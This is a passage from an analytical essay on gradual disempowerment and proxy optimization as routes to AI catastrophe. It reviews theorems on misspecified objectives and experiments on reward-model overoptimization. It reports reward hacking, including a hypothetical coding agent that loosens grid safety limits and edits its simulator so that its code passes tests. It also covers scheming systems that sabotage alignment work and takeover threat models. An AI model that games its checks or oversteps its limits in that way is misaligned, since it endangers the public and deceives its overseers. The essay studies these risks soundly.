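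That label fits the production web better than the perfect storm, because a biological attack would be intentional. The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk concerns how a catastrophe unfolds, not what the systems involved were trying to do. Critch describes a "flash war" in which two countries set their defences to retaliate automatically and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. That war would be as abrupt as any AI takeover, but no system in it seeks influence, and it could happen without anyone optimizing a flawed proxy.

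The distinction affects how one reasons about the premises. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses it to argue that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of the ways humanity might survive AI needs to be more complex to cover slower mechanisms. The non-correction premise needs similar care, because people might repair most of the damage that AI does in each decade and still reach a point at which they could not withstand one more shock.

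### Objections and replies

The fullest critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is a set of rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper and posted online in 2025. Its main claim is that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control of everyone else. The critic accepts that all of humanity could lose control even if developers had solved technical alignment, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

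If AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, the income goes to the people who own the capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from newly built systems may drive those wages down, and governments can tax whatever is left. Most people could still become poor compared with the owners, but humanity's wealth would not pass to the machines. Kulveit and colleagues' paper offers a partial reply to this argument, taken from Beren Millidge: English landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison shows that old wealth may not protect its holders when an economy changes quickly. But the entrepreneurs were also people, so it doesn't show that humanity as a whole could lose its wealth.

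Politics raises a harder problem for the paper. The critic asks how competition would disempower even the heads of leading states and AI companies, who may number only a few dozen. Kulveit and colleagues explain in detail why governments might stop caring about ordinary citizens, but say much less about why these leaders would lose control as well. If they kept control, the outcome could be terrible, and perhaps permanent, but some humans would still be choosing it.

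Advice from AI strengthens the objection. Suppose a president asks a truthful and very capable assistant where current policy will lead, and it answers that in twenty years nobody in the government will be able to change course. The president would have good reason to listen. The assistant could also help negotiate limits with rival leaders, and agreements are easier to keep when a few parties deal with one another repeatedly. The critic thinks leaders with such advisers would probably avoid their own disempowerment.

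Defenders of the paper answer that much depends on what "aligned" means. An assistant that does what its developer wants will give frank warnings only if the developer wants them. Users may not want them either, since the same person can want comfort now and freedom later, and an assistant that avoids dwelling on the future at a user's request is still following instructions. People also fail to act on good information. Scientists have warned about climate change for decades without an adequate response, partly because a country that cuts its emissions alone bears the cost and gets little of the benefit. Good advice might therefore not be enough. But for everyone to lose control, nearly all powerful people would have to ignore the advice or fail to act on it for years while their own position got worse.

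The objection that gradual disempowerment "relies on misalignment" has less force against the proxy story, which starts with systems that are somewhat misaligned. For example, an assistant trained on customers' ratings will learn to leave out warnings if customers prefer reassurance. The objection gives a reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment could happen with well-aligned AI, which is a separate question from whether proxies could cause it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants that a version with moderate misalignment and no power-seeking is distinctive and worth considering, and compares it to Christiano's "going out with a whimper".

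The critic doubts that moderate misalignment would last, because people would set millions of fast AI systems to work on improving alignment. If those systems were fairly well aligned, they would make progress, and the progress would build on itself. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work while pretending to help, but that would be a case of scheming. In an intermediate case, the systems would chase rewards without hiding anything, but the critic expects people to notice that. The proxy story depends on this intermediate case persisting, so its proponents need to explain why people would fail to notice the problem or would notice it and leave it alone.

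The critic does sketch a world in which people leave the problem alone, and found it more convincing than expected. About 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of others adapt the leaders' systems for sale. Firms gain an advantage by using AI systems that sometimes pursue worthless projects of their own. The people who profit come to believe that this is fine, or that the distant future doesn't matter. They choose assistants that play down the danger and treat warnings as an attack on their status. More cautious people keep some wealth, but they start fewer companies, and their share shrinks. No system has to plot against anyone, but some have aims besides their assigned proxies. If they start acting to keep resources for those aims, the sketch is no longer a case of proxy optimization alone.

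One of the paper's authors has also said in online discussion that a good part of his interest in gradual disempowerment comes from the thought that it makes an AI takeover more likely. That is a reason to worry about it, but this scenario combines proxy optimization with an AI takeover.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both Kulveit and colleagues' paper and Kasirzadeh's let technology drive events while people look on, and include only feedback that makes things worse. History suggests that people fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects similar resistance on a larger scale, perhaps with a bloc whose livelihoods depend on AI facing a movement of people it has displaced, and thinks the future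 could branch or reverse in ways that the gradual scenarios leave out.

The charge is partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues say little about who would organize resistance or how it might win. But they do discuss checks and balances at length, and argue that these would weaken as people lost economic and military leverage. The Luddites are a weak precedent for Jedlička, who concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The Luddites also faced a government that depended on human soldiers, whereas a highly automated state would not. Resistance would have its best chance early, while employers still needed the strikers.

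In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett asked whether peaceful disempowerment might be good from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that aristocrats lost influence as industry grew, and few people now regret it. The comparison fits the milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable while their share of power declines, but it fits the harsher one badly. The aristocrats' descendants could take jobs, vote and own property in a society that still needed people.

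## When maximizing a proxy does serious harm in theory

The police example and the production web both rely on the gap premise, that pushing an important proxy far enough seriously harms the goal behind it. Cases such as under-recorded crime make the premise plausible, but they cannot show whether the harm is usual or occasional. Several researchers have studied this question mathematically by defining a simplified world and proving what happens when a powerful optimizer maximizes the wrong quantity in it.

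### A world with a limited budget

Neth's definition of proxy optimization is based on a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), in which a person can change the world only through a robot. The person wants more of every feature of the world, but the robot's proxy leaves some of them out.

Each feature has a floor, the lowest value it can take. A cost function c limits the robot to states s where c(s) ≤ 0. The cost rises with every feature, so once it reaches zero, the robot can increase one feature only by decreasing another. The robot changes the state of the world until the proxy is as high as these limits allow. The model does not require the robot to seek influence or deceive anyone, so it describes purely non-adversarial optimization.

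Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation service. True utility is the sum of four features its designer cares about: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the four features' squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard, so the designer's proxy covers only revenue and engagement. In their calculation, true utility rises at first as optimization proceeds, levels off and then falls quickly, and the same eventually happens whichever two features the proxy covers. If no feature can fall below zero, the highest possible true utility is 20, with 5 of each feature. Maximizing the proxy gives about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and nothing of the other two, for a true utility of about 14.1.

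The first theorem covers any continuous proxy that increases with each feature it includes. If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum in that state. To see why, suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free part of the budget, and use that part to raise a feature in the proxy. The proxy would then increase, so the state could not have been final.

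Neth points out that this proof works even if the person doesn't care about the features in the proxy. Suppose a school wants pupils to learn, and rewards attendance because the two have been correlated in the past. If attendance and learning compete for the same budget, maximizing attendance reduces learning to its minimum, however strong the earlier correlation was.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that everything competes for one budget. A farm that maximizes its harvests over many years cannot let soil fertility fall to its minimum, even though fertility is missing from the proxy, because poor soil would reduce the harvests.

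Even where the theorem applies, it does not prove that harm occurs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that driving the omitted features to their minimum values "may not even be suboptimal", since those features might matter less than what the robot gains by giving them up.

### Neth's example in numbers

Neth uses a world with two features to show how much depends on the details. Let x be happiness and y be beauty. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can fall below 0, and the budget is

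2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature doubles the resources the robot uses on it, so moderate amounts of both features take fewer resources than a large amount of one. In the best feasible state, x and y are both about 3.32, which gives a true utility of about 6.64. Maximizing x alone pushes y down to 0. That leaves 19 units of resources for 2^x, so x and true utility are both about 4.25.

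Whether this counts as harm depends on where the world started. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at (2, 2). In the second case, optimizing the bad proxy leaves the person slightly better off.

The floor can matter far more than the starting point. The table shows the highest attainable x for several values of y, including some that are possible only if the floor is below 0.

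| y | Highest affordable x (the proxy) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Lowering the floor on beauty from 0 to −10 lets the optimizer raise the proxy by about 0.07, and true utility drops to about −5.7. The budget keeps the proxy from ever exceeding 4.33 in this world, so lowering the floor from −10 to −100 would raise the proxy by less than 0.0001, while true utility would fall to about −96. An optimizer that fully maximizes the proxy would make even this trade, because beauty has no weight in the proxy.

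### When the harm has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalizes the last rows of the table. They call optimization costly at level v if true utility ends up at or below v as the proxy approaches its highest possible value. They ask when optimization is costly at every level, however low.

Neth's Compactness condition requires that, for every level v, the set of states that satisfy the budget and have a true utility of at least v is compact. This means that the set includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Roughly, if someone keeps changing the world in one direction, eventually either the budget runs out or true utility falls below v. The condition does not involve the floors.

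If Compactness holds, optimizing any proxy that omits a feature is costly at any chosen level v, provided that the omitted feature's floor is low enough. The proof resembles the earlier one. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states worth at least v has the highest proxy score. From that state, if the floor allows it, the robot can lower an omitted feature to increase one in the proxy. The resulting state has a higher proxy score, so it must be worth less than v. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if Compactness fails, the robot could maximize some proxy without this guaranteed loss.

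Diminishing returns make Compactness more likely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true utility gained from a small increase in the feature, divided by the cost of that increase. They prove that Compactness holds if every feature's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the feature grows, given some further conditions on utility and cost. At the corner (4.25, 0) in Neth's example, a little extra budget would add 19 times as much true utility if spent on beauty as on happiness, but a robot maximizing the proxy would spend it on happiness.

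Without diminishing returns, maximizing a proxy can be harmless no matter how low the floors are. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit of x the robot gives up lets it add a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so true utility always rises with the proxy. If the proxy were x instead, maximizing it would reduce true utility.

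One of Neth's two objections to treating Compactness as the explanation of proxy failure is that the theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. His example with happiness and beauty satisfies Compactness, yet a person who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off because the floor at 0 stops the optimizer.

He also objects that Compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If true utility can never fall below some value v, every state is worth at least v, so only the budget restricts the set. The robot can lower features forever without exceeding the budget, so the set is unbounded and therefore not compact. But proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. To show this, Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks the states in the same order. Compactness now fails, yet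 maximizing x still leads away from the best state and into the corner.

This objection matters for existential catastrophe, which does not require true utility to fall without limit. With beauty's floor at −10, the rescaled utility drops from about 0.998 at (3, 3) to about 0.003, a finite loss that leaves almost nothing of value.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every feasible state that maximizes true utility. When it holds, maximizing the proxy cannot lead to a best state, because doing so drives every omitted feature to its minimum. Neth compares the features to parties bargaining over fixed resources. The omitted features are like parties with no representative, and a good agreement would still give those parties something.

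Missing the best state is a weak failure, since the outcome may still be better than the present. In Neth's example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, including (2, 2), and a person who starts there ends up better off.

Actual Balance instead compares the outcome with the present. It holds if some omitted feature is above its floor now and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present state. When it holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it was at the start. In the example, every feasible state without beauty is worth at most 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

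Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the present world is somewhat well rounded, though far from the best possible. He mentions Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence before learning why somebody put it up. Actual Balance also assumes less about the true goal than Compactness does. It needs only a ranking of states, which may leave some pairs uncompared. People who can't agree on an exact measure of welfare might still agree that a world with human health at its lowest possible level would be worse than today's.

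Neither condition determines how large the loss is. Neth measures it in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is how much worse the proxy-maximizing state is than the best feasible state, and actual proxy loss is how much worse it is than the starting state. In his example, the ideal loss is about 2.4. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), where a negative loss is a gain. If beauty's minimum is −10, the actual loss from (3, 3) rises to about 11.7. The balance conditions guarantee only that the corresponding loss is above zero, so a university department that publishes worthless papers and a civilization that destroys itself would both satisfy them.

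Neth also warns that all these results concern the long run. They describe the state that optimization approaches, but we can't infer from them how quickly it gets there without adding assumptions about the route. A robot that starts at (3, 3) and wastes nothing would raise true utility to 6.58, by spending the unused budget on happiness, before it began to sacrifice beauty. Proxy optimization can therefore do good for some time, and people might update the proxy or stop optimizing it before it does harm.

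The robot in the model can also change every feature, so the model builds in a very strong form of the delegation premise. Neth notes that in practice, unrelated events or a lack of control might keep omitted features from reaching their floors, although he thinks it would be unwise to count on this.

### Models based on error and information

A proxy can also be connected to its goal without a shared budget. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) start from the model of regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. They apply pressure by raising the threshold m that an outcome must score above. Earlier work of this kind, including *On Goodhart's law*, assumed that the error was independent of the goal, but Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption.

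If the goal and the error are jointly normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selection keeps helping on average, as it does with independent errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart because outcomes keep improving even though the proxy becomes nearly useless for choosing among the remaining options.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also give a case in which optimization does harm. The goal follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, and very large errors are most likely where the goal is small. Raising the threshold on the proxy then drives the average value of the goal towards its minimum. For one choice of parameters, the average is about 1/m² when the threshold m is large, so outcomes that score above 20 have an average true value of about 0.0025. Something similar might happen if the firms that produced the least value inflated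 their accounts the most, so that an investor who chose only the highest reported profits would mostly choose frauds. Knowing only that a proxy is imperfect is therefore not enough to tell whether optimizing it will help or do harm, because that depends on how the errors are distributed.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a more pessimistic result. In its model, the true reward always lies between −1 and 1, so the result does not depend on unlimited losses. A designer gives an agent a fixed proxy that scores outcomes, and the agent knows its environment well enough to choose the policy that maximizes it.

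Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network knows nothing about its environment or what its designer wants, so it will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward function might rearrange the world into something nobody would value. They define a catastrophe as performance below a threshold V that lies between these two baselines, so an outcome can count as a catastrophe without anyone dying.

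They then calculate how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to avoid a catastrophe. Under their assumptions,

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V, ε).

In this formula, p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most easily attained outcome if it tried. The quantity ε is the average true reward from optimizing an unrelated objective, plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as ε approaches zero. The factor 1/p appears because a single safe outcome identified by the proxy may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to rank a long list of alternatives correctly.

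The formula can give a fairly small number. If p is one in a million, V is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to require far more. An outcome in their model is a whole history of observations, which might take terabytes to describe, and they think a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of these histories.

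Marklund and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. Human preferences have much more structure. Someone who objects to one blackout will object to most blackouts, so a designer can rule out a vast number of outcomes in one sentence. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups with identical rewards, and argue that a designer would probably still need a prohibitive amount of information. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work, and this is the weakest part of the case for their conclusion.

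Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent earns reward for reducing the number of outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. There are fewer outages, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that designers can usually fix a particular fault of this kind once they find it, and that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. But they worry that a very capable agent has too many other ways to fail for designers to rule them all out in advance.

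### From serious harm to existential harm

A catastrophic blackout could kill many people and still leave humanity's long-term potential intact. Whether maximizing a proxy causes this kind of disaster or an existential one depends on the kind of feature the proxy omits. If a recommendation service minimizes the diversity of its content, its users see monotonous content. For existential harm, the omitted feature must be something like human survival or human control over society. It must be able to fall to a ruinous level, and lowering it must keep increasing the proxy all the way to that level.

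The general theorems assume these facts. *Extinction Risks from AI* lists conditions a model would have to meet to be very informative about whether extreme optimization causes extinction. For example, some of its outcomes would have to represent extinction, and the optimizer would have to be able to dismantle almost any part of its surroundings. Things people care about, such as happiness, could not be basic quantities in the model, because much of the difficulty lies in defining them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no outcome that represents extinction, and it treats well-being as a basic number. *Extinction Risks from AI* suggests that a model meeting all the conditions might be too complex to analyse rigorously, so we may not have a stronger theorem soon.

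In Critch's production web, production clearly trades off against human survival, because machines use up the oxygen and drinking water that people need. But a firm that sells to people needs living customers, much as the farm needs fertile soil. This dependence protects human survival even if no firm targets it, but the protection would weaken if machines became the main customers. The loss of bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues describe could therefore make an existing proxy far more dangerous without anyone changing it.

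People also maintain many floors deliberately, such as safety standards and legal rights. Floors are fixed in the models, but a company can lobby to lower a real floor that reduces its profits. An AI system could do this lobbying without being influence-seeking, if lobbying is part of the job the company gave it.

Because an existential catastrophe requires a ruinous feature, a critic of the gap premise can also reasonably reply that people don't have to write down everything they value to avoid one. They only have to keep a few vital features above a ruinous level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot could hold every omitted feature constant, a proxy that weighed its own features correctly would do no harm, and protecting only the vital ones would prevent the worst harm. This reply works better for survival than for control. Governments can count how many people are alive,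 so a target can include survival fairly directly. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much say people have over their future, and officials could go on signing decisions long after they had stopped understanding them.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) try to show that optimizing imperfect proxies could lead to an irreversible loss of control. They add that a trained model would fall short of even a perfectly specified objective, because training data are finite, no model can represent every possible solution, and training stops before it finds the best one. Since nobody can know in advance at what point further optimization becomes harmful, they call for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that the harmful point is close or that the harm would be existential.

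Maier and colleagues rely on instrumental convergence to get from harm to a loss of control. This is the idea that agents with very different goals would all benefit from staying in operation, becoming more capable and resisting correction. An AI system that acts this way is seeking influence, so their conclusion does not follow from proxy optimization alone. For proxy optimization alone to cause a loss of control, the ordinary pursuit of the proxy would have to reduce human control by itself. This would happen if, for example, companies removed human approval from one decision after another because waiting for it lost them sales.

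## How much optimization pressure proxy failure takes

The theorems about limited budgets describe the long run and, as Neth warned, don't establish how soon the harm arrives. To test the pressure premise, we need to know how far an optimizer can push a proxy before performance on the true goal starts to fall. Researchers have measured this in language models, where they can raise the pressure in small steps and score the results at each one.

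### Counting candidates and nats

The simplest way to apply optimization pressure is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to the same question, and the user receives only the one that a scoring program rates highest. The scoring program is usually a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Its score is the proxy. Increasing n increases the pressure without changing the language model.

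KL divergence can also measure how far retraining moves a model from the original. Each possible answer has a logarithm, which is the natural log of the ratio of the new model's probability for that answer to the original model's. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new model's answers, measured in nats. For example, if a model now always gives an answer it used to give one time in 1,000, it has moved by log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

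For best-of-n selection, the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. Ordinary answers are spread evenly between u = 0 and u = 1. The winner of n candidates has density n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 candidates must all rank below it. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the winners gives the formula. The result is about 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 12.8 for n = 1,000,000. Going from a thousand candidates to a million takes a thousand times as much work but adds only about 6.9 nats.

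*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula gives an upper bound, not an exact value. For example, if a model has only two equally likely answers to a question, its behaviour cannot move by more than log 2, or about 0.7 nats, however large n is.

A few nats of optimization can still change which answers users see. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that when the highest-scoring of 64 candidate answers is selected, it comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. A reward model could be accurate on the other 99% of answers and do well on every standard test, yet still lead to poor selections.

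### The gold-model experiments

Later work builds on the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true goal. They used the gold model to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

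The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

- Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement over the original model, in standard deviations of the gold score. Roughly, α determines how fast the score improves at first, and β determines how soon it stops improving.

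The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates. The gain there is 1.25 standard deviations, and it disappears at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion candidates. If β were half as large, the peak would move to 25 nats, so a modest improvement in the proxy can put the turning point beyond any search a developer could practically run.

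The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues found that it takes far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. KL divergence therefore can't be used to compare optimization pressure across methods. Some of it may even come from changes that don't affect the score, such as changes in wording that the reward model ignores.

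Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they ran searches of up to 60,000 candidates, about 10 nats. On these curves, the score on the true goal eventually falls without limit, but no experiment has applied nearly enough optimization to test that.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may score an absurdly long answer even higher if longer answers were better throughout its training data. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so it took more optimization pressure to make them fail. More training comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

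The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this finding comes from only two model sizes, and cites other work in which more capable agents often exploited a flawed reward more, getting higher proxy scores and lower true ones.

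The gold model is also a proxy for human judgement, as one of the paper's examples shows. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural vulnerability and scored 0.55, higher than the sponge, though most people would prefer the sponge. The experiments measure how quickly a small model's scores diverge from a large model's, and any further gap between the large model's scores and human judgement would add to that.

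### Later measurements

Experiments since 2022 have found similar curves under other conditions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied training methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too when GPT-4's judgements served as the true goal. Correcting for answer length, which models commonly exploit, did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

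Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined the effect of the amount of feedback. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and searched up to 8,192 answers per question. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A formula based on the logarithm itself fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

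Their theory also gives a rule for how hard to optimize, which is that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore only double the budget. Since the KL of best-of-n selection also grows logarithmically, the number of candidates a developer can safely try rises roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. On this view, the level of pressure at which a proxy fails rises with the amount of feedback. A developer can stay below the peak by collecting feedback as fast as the search expands, which is easier when the goal is a readable summary than when it is a well-governed country.

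Gui and colleagues tested reward models against real correctness instead of a gold model. They used 13 reward models and five sets of problems with checkable answers, including mathematics, science and programming, with 32 candidate answers for each problem. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and problem set, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as good as the average answer. In the other six, which all involved writing code, they were worse.

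These failures needed very little optimization pressure. With one reward model, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by about 6 percentage points at n = 32, which is only 2.5 nats of pressure. Three others made results worse as soon as there was more than one candidate to choose from, and correctness fell by 8 to 17 points. One of the three, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the failure.

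Results also differ between studies of the same problems. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the familiar rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while Gui and colleagues found no statistically supported fall there with up to 256 candidates. The outcome seems to depend on the combination of language model, reward model and task. It also depends on the selection rule, since *From Curiosity to Caution* removed the fall by subtracting a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead proposes tuning the strength of selection so that it stops near the peak.

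### Why rare errors matter most

How much optimization it takes for a proxy to fail depends in large part on how common very large errors are. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, a correct answer is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the proxy score is this value plus a random error. If an answer scores 100, either it is correct and the error was 99, or it is incorrect and the error was 100. How strongly the score indicates a correct answer depends on how much rarer an error of 100 is than an error of 99.

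| Distribution of the error | How many times more common an error of 99 is than one of 100 | Chance that the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | About 10^43 | Almost 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Power law, density proportional to 1/x³ | 1.03 | 51% |

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this for when true values have an upper limit and errors are independent of them. With normal errors, more selection raises the average true value towards its maximum. With Laplace errors, the average levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, such as the power law in the table, it returns to its level before selection, because extreme scores are then almost entirely due to error.

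Developers often penalize a model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this safeguard can fail if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. The model can then get an enormous average proxy score while barely changing its behaviour by that measure.

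For example, suppose a model produces an answer with a proxy score of a million once in a trillion attempts. Retraining makes it give that answer once in 100,000 attempts. The average proxy score rises by 10, but the KL divergence is less than 0.0002 nats, so the penalty is tiny. The other 99,999 answers in every 100,000 are no better or worse than before.

Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", but "catastrophic" has a much weaker meaning here than in "existential catastrophe". They mean that the proxy rises sharply while true value ends up no higher than before optimization. An assistant that gave fairly useful advice before training would give equally useful advice afterwards. The company would have wasted its money, but nobody else would be worse off. Kwa and colleagues also show that weakening the penalty raises true value without limit if errors are light-tailed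 and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit.

For true value to fall below its starting level, the errors have to be related to it. One way is for bad answers to have more variable scores than good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for this case. Let correct answers have a mean score μc and standard deviation σc, and incorrect answers a lower mean μw and a larger standard deviation σw. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

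n = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this happens at about 7 candidates. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it takes about 3,000. All the errors here are normally distributed, so light tails alone don't make a proxy safe.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the largest errors occur where the goal is smallest, and the goal also ends below its starting level. The goal falls faster when the error has a somewhat lighter tail. With one such tail, the goal's average at a threshold of 20 is about 0.0001 instead of 0.0025. How errors relate to the goal can therefore matter more than how heavy their tail is.

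Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. Scores from the 7-billion-parameter model, Starling, were ambiguous on random tokens but looked light-tailed on the chat model's text, which is closer to what Starling would score in use.

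The researchers then searched directly for text that Starling would score very highly. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have taken about 13 nats of optimization, as much as choosing the best of more than a million candidates. Doing so would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This is evidence against heavy-tailed error in these two models, at least of the kind the researchers' theorem requires.

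The evidence for light tails is limited, because Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of scores rather than errors, and they think real errors probably aren't independent of true value. In Gui and colleagues' tests, a Starling model with 7 billion parameters was also one of the three that made code worse from the start. The spread of the top scores was no better than chance at predicting where a limit on n would help. The correctness of the top-scoring answers predicted this almost perfectly, but so did the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy.

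The term "heavy tail" can mislead because papers define it differently. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the shape of the tail for each question and selects answers more cautiously where it is heavy. But it limits scores to a fixed range and calls the tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum, so its results don't test Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

Testing a proxy on a sample of one size can't rule out failures in larger samples. Gui and colleagues show that a defect confined to the top millionth of scores has almost no effect until the number of candidates approaches a million. A developer who tests a proxy with 1,000 candidates therefore learns little about what happens in a search over a million.

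### From one model to a society

Experiments on chat answers bear on the pressure premise only if some feature of them carries over to institutions. The number of candidates carries over most easily. If the city with the AI-run complaints office tries 1,000 versions of its complaint form and keeps the one that produces the fewest complaints, it applies 5.9 nats of selection. If 1,000 cities do the same and then all copy the form with the fewest complaints, they have in effect chosen the best of a million versions, which is 12.8 nats. If nobody copies the winner, each city's search still applies only 5.9 nats. Competition between firms can add pressure in the same way when rivals copy whichever product sells best.

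The effect of the extra selection again depends on the tails. With normally distributed scores, the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations above average and the best of a million about 4.9. If the chance of a score above x is instead 1/x², the same increase in sample size raises the typical best score from about 32 to about 1,000. Kwa and colleagues point out that heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world, so a proxy such as profit may behave differently from the reward models they tested.

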